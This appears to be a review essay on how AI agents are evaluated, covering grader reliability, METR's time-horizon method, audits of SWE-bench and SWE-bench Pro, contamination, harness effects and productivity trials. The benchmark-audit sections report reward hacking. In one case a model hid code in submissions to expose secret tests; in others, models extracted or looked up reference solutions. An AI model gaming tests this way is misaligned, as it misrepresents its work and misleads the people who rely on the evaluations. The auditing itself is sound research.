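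Each task written for a model grader also has safety criteria, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one of these criteria. Astra had the lowest failure rate, at 9.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest, at 24.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of runs, partly because it often left no files in two of the harnesses. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion.

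Some of these failures could be costly. On a task about freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. On another task, nearly 80% of attempts failed to arrange cover for a child's school pickup, and even an answer that never mentioned the pickup counted as a safety failure. The safety rate therefore reflects both harmful advice and incomplete answers.

The model GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. To check its grading, people graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing Sol's verdicts, and their verdicts matched Sol's on 89.9% of 278 decisions. Sol was less accurate when it reported a safety failure. People confirmed only 10 of the 17 it reported in the sample, so the true rate of safety failures may be lower than 15.7%.

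Disagreement on a single criterion matters because a task usually has seven or eight criteria, and failing one fails the attempt. When the researchers had the grader judge 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An inconsistent grader makes an agent look less consistent than it is, because three equally good answers can get different verdicts. This probably explains some of Astra's mixed results. Thinkingbox avoids most of this problem by checking the records with code.

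### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind also tests for repeated success, but with much simpler questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, that cover 20 basic capabilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The test is meant to measure whether a model answers correctly every time, including when the question changes slightly. Google publishes the results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and says that leading models have made significant progress over six months.

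LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an Italian news article, dates the announcement to 24 November and notes that this is not an independent evaluation, since Google develops some of the leading models. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a competition that runs until 15 December. Adding questions because models fail them will keep the test difficult, but it means the test cannot show how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

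The exam tests answers to single questions, so a high score would not show that an agent can finish a long job. A low score would be a reason to doubt that it can, because agents have to read signs, forms and screens correctly many times during a task, and even rare misreadings add up.

### Objections to separate measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater accuracy ensures consistency only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current agents are far from that limit. The arithmetic supports them. If attempts are independent, an agent with a pass@1 of 99% must have a pass^3 between 97% and 99%, so its consistency can vary little. At a pass@1 of 62.5%, pass^3 can be anywhere from 24.4% to 62.5%.

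The objection has some merit. In ShellBench, the four models with the highest averages also had the four highest rates of succeeding on all three attempts, in the same order, so someone choosing among them could have relied on the average. In Thinkingbox, the average would have shown that Claude Opus 5 was better than Kimi-K3, but not that the number of tasks it completed on every attempt was more than twice Kimi-K3's. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions also doesn't show how well a model does when users reword them.

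Variation can also be welcome. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every day would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose. Those are mostly the measures of an agent's actions, which make up a ninth of the overall reliability score. Pass^k and outcome consistency depend only on whether each attempt succeeded, so a writing assistant could produce a different poem every time and still score perfectly on both if every poem was good.

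The Princeton study's narrow scope is a more serious problem. The study acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that another harness might have given different results. With only 26 airline tasks, a different result on one task changes a model's accuracy by almost four points. Setting the randomness to zero may also have made some models look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

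Other tests now support part of the study's conclusion. In Thinkingbox, ShellBench and the desktop experiments, which used different tasks, harnesses and graders, agents often failed on tasks they had completed before. But none of these tests followed successive generations of models over two years, so the finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy still depends mainly on the Princeton data, which end with models released in May 2026.

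## Measurements of the length of task agents can finish

METR has used the method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to measure 50% time horizons for models going back to GPT-2 (2019). These horizons are measured by how long the tasks take humans. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for 12 hours.

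### How METR measures a time horizon

The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has to be a single coherent job, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can count as one long task because each fix exposes another fault.

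METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so that one very slow person has less influence. If two people need two hours and eight hours, the length is four hours instead of the ordinary average of five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

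The agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length, which is the same as assuming that

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. The fit chooses the two numbers h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and when β is 1, this is the rating curve from the theory of long tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

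t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of its tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
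| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added to METR's chart in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

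The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, after publishing those five rows. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat, according to METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of its data lie on the high part of the curve, and a flatter curve through them reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat too high. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

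The intervals are so wide that small differences between neighbouring models mean little. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 200 times that of GPT-4, a difference far larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

### How fast the horizon doubles

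In its first paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 release gives several doubling times, depending on the starting year and the set of tasks.

| Models released from | First task suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. If the trend continues, these rates give very different dates for when agents could finish months-long research projects.

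Fits that start in later years give higher rates because the horizon seems to have grown faster since about 2024, and these fits leave out the slower years. They are also based on fewer models.

The choice of tasks matters too. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (For models from before 2023, it reused the old estimates, so the two figures in the top row are not independent.)

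The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so this unevenness may account for some of the rapid growth in that period, but it can't account for the growth since.

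The trend has held up better than the individual horizons under outside checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the published trend.

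### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's ratios are much lower. Its original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.09. For Opus 4.6, the numbers in METR's March post imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Uneven difficulty among tasks of the same length can produce ratios like these. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

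Suppose an agent faces three equally common kinds of task and has a constant risk of failure within each, with half-lives of 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. On tasks that take people 8.5 hours, it succeeds less than 1% of the time on the first kind, 55% on the second and 94% on the third. The average is 50%, so its 50% horizon is 8.5 hours. But failures on the first kind lower its average to 80% on tasks that take people only 64 minutes. The ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is therefore 0.125, even though the half-life model holds exactly for each kind of task.

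Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the type of curve METR fits. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Such failures are extremely unlikely under a steep curve, so a few of them flatten the whole fit, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon rose to over two hours, and its ratio to the 50% horizon more than doubled. Errors in the task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

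In its March post, METR also fitted a version of its curve in which all models share one slope. This version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It gives a ratio of about 0.19 for Opus 4.6, still well below 0.32, so the gap does not come entirely from METR's usual curve.

Critics often object that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons at 80% success are much shorter, though they are growing at a similar rate. METR agrees that nobody should hand an agent every task shorter than its 50% horizon, and wrote in its January note that some work needs success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating.

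METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it can't measure them. Its note estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every 99% horizon would be zero. Extending the fitted curve would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this is no substitute for measurement because the possible curves differ most at that level. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are alike, but both come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent evidence.

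### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. But only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR called the suite nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, and when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

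Close to the limit, a few tasks can greatly change the result. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but it has published 34. When those 34 are excluded, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. For instance, Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of work.

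Cheating made the problem worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which evaluated the model in June 2026, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol exposed the task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

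| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

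METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the general trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

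### Few measured human times

People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and METR estimated the length of the rest. For tasks with both an estimate and measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A single person's time was not much more accurate, with about 80% within a factor of three.

Random errors of this size bias the results. Many of the tasks with the longest estimates are ones whose lengths researchers have overestimated, so strong models that finish them appear to have longer horizons than they do. In its March post, METR tries to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to no noise. This correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR stresses that this estimate is uncertain and that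 the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

Other choices push the figures the other way. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up on a task after six hours is evidence that it takes longer than that.

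Witkin also calls the group of people METR timed exceedingly small and biased. METR defends the number of tasks and timings mainly on grounds of cost, saying in its January note that building and timing tasks was so expensive that the team did the least it could to get a sound result. It adds that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even sizeable timing errors would barely change the long-run trend. This second argument is weaker for recent growth, which depends on the long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

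### Clean tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, require no knowledge of earlier work, and mostly require no cooperation with others. A program can score the results. Most jobs are messier. Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges the differences. In its own research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole. METR still considers the horizon useful for comparing models over time.

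The human times are also for someone new to the job. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and an employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while horizons based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. However, he takes those longer horizons from a projection that uses a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements. He also makes the comparison at 80%, where the results are especially sensitive to the choice of curve. The gap is smaller at 50%, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46% success in October on research tasks of two to four hours. Those tasks are still far shorter than the 16 hours or more that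 METR found for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier, and unfamiliarity with the job may explain only part of the difference.

Time horizons for software may also be a poor guide to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, an agent with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer work, though the ratio may have changed since 2025.

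Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) to any use of human time as the measure of difficulty. METR's March post concedes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. In SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. METR's January note still has no explanation for this.

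For its November update, METR tested models on work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

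## Audits of the tests themselves

A benchmark score can mislead in four ways. The grader may be wrong, or the agent may have got the answer without doing the work. The harness may have helped or hindered the model, or the grader may check less than a user needs. In 2025 and 2026, auditors examined several well-known tests for these faults, and some of the auditors worked for the companies that build the models or the tests. Some of the errors they found made scores too high and others made them too low, so readers can't apply a standard correction.

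### Tests that reject correct work

A wrong answer key usually makes agents look worse than they are. An agent that does the right thing fails, and one that does the wrong thing passes only if its mistake matches the one in the key. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 faulty tasks out of their study, almost half of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If all 24 marked correct work as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set.

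Software tests have a similar weakness. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. The grader then runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the agent has not seen, and older tests that check whether anything else broke. The developers wrote the new tests for their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with this flaw by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

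A second review found many that the first had missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails at once.
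- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests cover them all.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been faulty problems.

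OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. At its launch, the best models solved only about 23% of its public tasks, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Eight months later, the best models solved 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

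Some of these faults make scores too high. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose overly lenient tests as the main fault, and an incomplete fix can pass such tests. These tasks don't fully explain the high scores, however. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken, and only about 69 of those 249 have lenient tests as their main fault. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed a requirement that the description left out, or it may have had access to the answer.

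### Answers seen in training

Contamination means that a model has seen a test's problems or solutions during training, which makes its score too high. The code and fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate version of the software that introduced it. The 31 problems make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

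OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given each problem and its solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced the real fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini gave details of one fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the problem's ID number.

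This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI published only selected examples and didn't say how many problems were affected. It also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but doesn't estimate how much this raises scores. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI had another model check the strong cases for this, and people reviewed the published ones.

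Scale AI tried to prevent contamination in SWE-bench Pro by choosing public code under licences that make AI developers less likely to train on it, and by adding 276 tasks from the private code of start-ups. On the private tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 17.8%. Contamination of the public tasks could explain these drops, but so could private code that is harder to work on. OpenAI's questioning method found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

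### Answers found during the test

An agent with tools can also get credit without doing the work by exploiting a weakness in the test during a run. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it inflates scores. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) counted cases of reward hacking among 3,810 passing runs across 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They work at Scale AI, so they were partly auditing their own company's benchmarks.

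One language model judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. A run counted as a violation only if it contained evidence showing how the agent got around the task, that the agent did so knowingly, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
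|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most of these cases, the agent had found a reference solution that the test's designers had accidentally left within its reach. Violations were rarer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.8%. Luo and colleagues also cite an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published solution in 57% of 731 runs.

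The sharp fall in violations among the newest models is hard to interpret. A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, and the task then drops out of the comparison. That effect explains little of the fall for Claude, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But the models did not all run under the same conditions, and some may have had less access to the solutions. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the fall to better behavior. Their table counts a task as having a violation if any passing attempt at it involved one, so the percentages are not shares of attempts.

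The evidence for the judges' accuracy is limited too. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into honest passes, violations and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31.

A violation doesn't show that the agent would have failed if it had worked honestly. To find out, someone has to close the loophole and run the task again. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks. On one software task, agents still passed without access to the solution. On an engineering task, three models had passed by fetching a published description of the robot they were meant to reconstruct. With that route closed, only one of nine new attempts succeeded. The third repair at first blocked the known route but left another copy of the protected material in place, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. A repaired test therefore needs new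 runs as well as a check that the known loophole is closed.

In most benchmarks, a few undeserved passes raise the score by a few points. They can distort a measurement far more if it depends on a small number of hard tasks. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can change a score even when the tasks and grader are sound. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score reflects how few actions an agent needs compared with people, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the agent won 62.7% of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. The rows show how much reasoning the model was set to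 do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in their columns, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at high effort, the difference is larger, at 45 points.

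In the standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later and carry those notes through the game. The Provider Adapter instead uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces earlier parts with a condensed version.

OpenAI had already tested these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

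The two Astra scores measure different things, and both can be valid. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores in that harness. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features available to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings of its real products. Although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, its argument is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the product. ARC Prize also ran both tests itself, but it can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, which is a drawback of that harness.

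Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

Most tests are less sensitive to the harness than this one. In ShellBench, for instance, the choice of harness changed the average score by only about two points, though the effect was larger for some models.

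### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Tests check whether code works, but a software project's maintainers also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not cause problems later. Test scores therefore tend to overstate how much of an agent's code is ready to use. METR has measured the difference twice.

The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that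 a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the developers had taken to do the whole task.

Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The second study addressed the latter weakness by recruiting maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It found that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, as its title, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), suggests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

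Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes to 95 problems, without being told who or what had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even the adjusted approval rates were on average 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

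Many rejections were for poor code quality, but some fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. It calls this evidence weak, because the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

METR told the maintainers in the study to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. Newer models may also do better, since METR tested none released after 2025.

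One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But OpenAI had chosen problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have faulty tests. METR's sample was small and came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Its count also leaves out faulty tests that rejected fixes that really were bad.

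### Checks that make a score more trustworthy

Keeping tasks hidden from developers protects against contamination but makes a test harder to audit. OpenAI, for example, could examine only the public part of SWE-bench Pro. A benchmark's owner can get some protection and some scrutiny by publishing a sample of tasks and letting an independent auditor see the rest.

Running the same task several times shows whether a pass was lucky. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 passes by five models on Terminal-Bench. For 68 of them, at least one of five runs at the same task failed.

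Repeated runs don't expose an agent that gets the answer improperly every time, so someone also has to read the transcripts. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues traced where each correct answer came from. They found no sign of the required work behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes, compared with 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5. Only 19 of 84 passes met this check and three others: the grader gave the same verdict again, the agent reported its results truthfully, and repeated runs agreed. This count is strict because it also excludes passes whose grader the researchers could not rerun.

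A good example of transcript review is *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks. Language models read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. The researchers released a list of the exploits they counted and the 11 borderline cases they did not, so that others can dispute their decisions.

A score should come with a description of the harness and the budget. ARC Prize publishes the cost and reasoning effort of each result. Astra's better score cost less than its worse one, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, documents the hardware used for its SWE-bench Pro scores. It also checked its harness by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

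Finally, people who know the work should review a random sample of both passes and failures. Reviewing only the failures would reveal tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. A small sample can catch a serious problem. If one pass in ten were undeserved, a careful reviewer who read 30 passes would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that was undeserved. If only one in a hundred were undeserved, the reviewer would have to read about 300 for a similar chance.

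## Evidence from agents at work

An agent that passes a benchmark may still not save its users time, because someone has to explain the job to it, check the result and fix the mistakes. The best way to find out is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a person may use AI for a task. Researchers have run few such trials with agents, and the trials are getting harder to run. Most other evidence comes from company records, interviews and surveys, which leave more doubt about what would have happened without AI. Most of it concerns agents that assist people rather than act unattended.

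### Randomised trials

Early trials gave everyone the same small task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. He, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that trials on isolated tasks found speed-ups of 21% to 56%.

Most programming work is different, because it means changing a large project without breaking the rest of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a randomized trial on this kind of work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks of their own choosing in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When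 AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date because it applies to models from early 2025. The developers' misjudgement still matters because many claims about AI at work depend on people's estimates of their own speed. These developers were experienced and knew their projects, yet on average they did not notice that AI had slowed them down.

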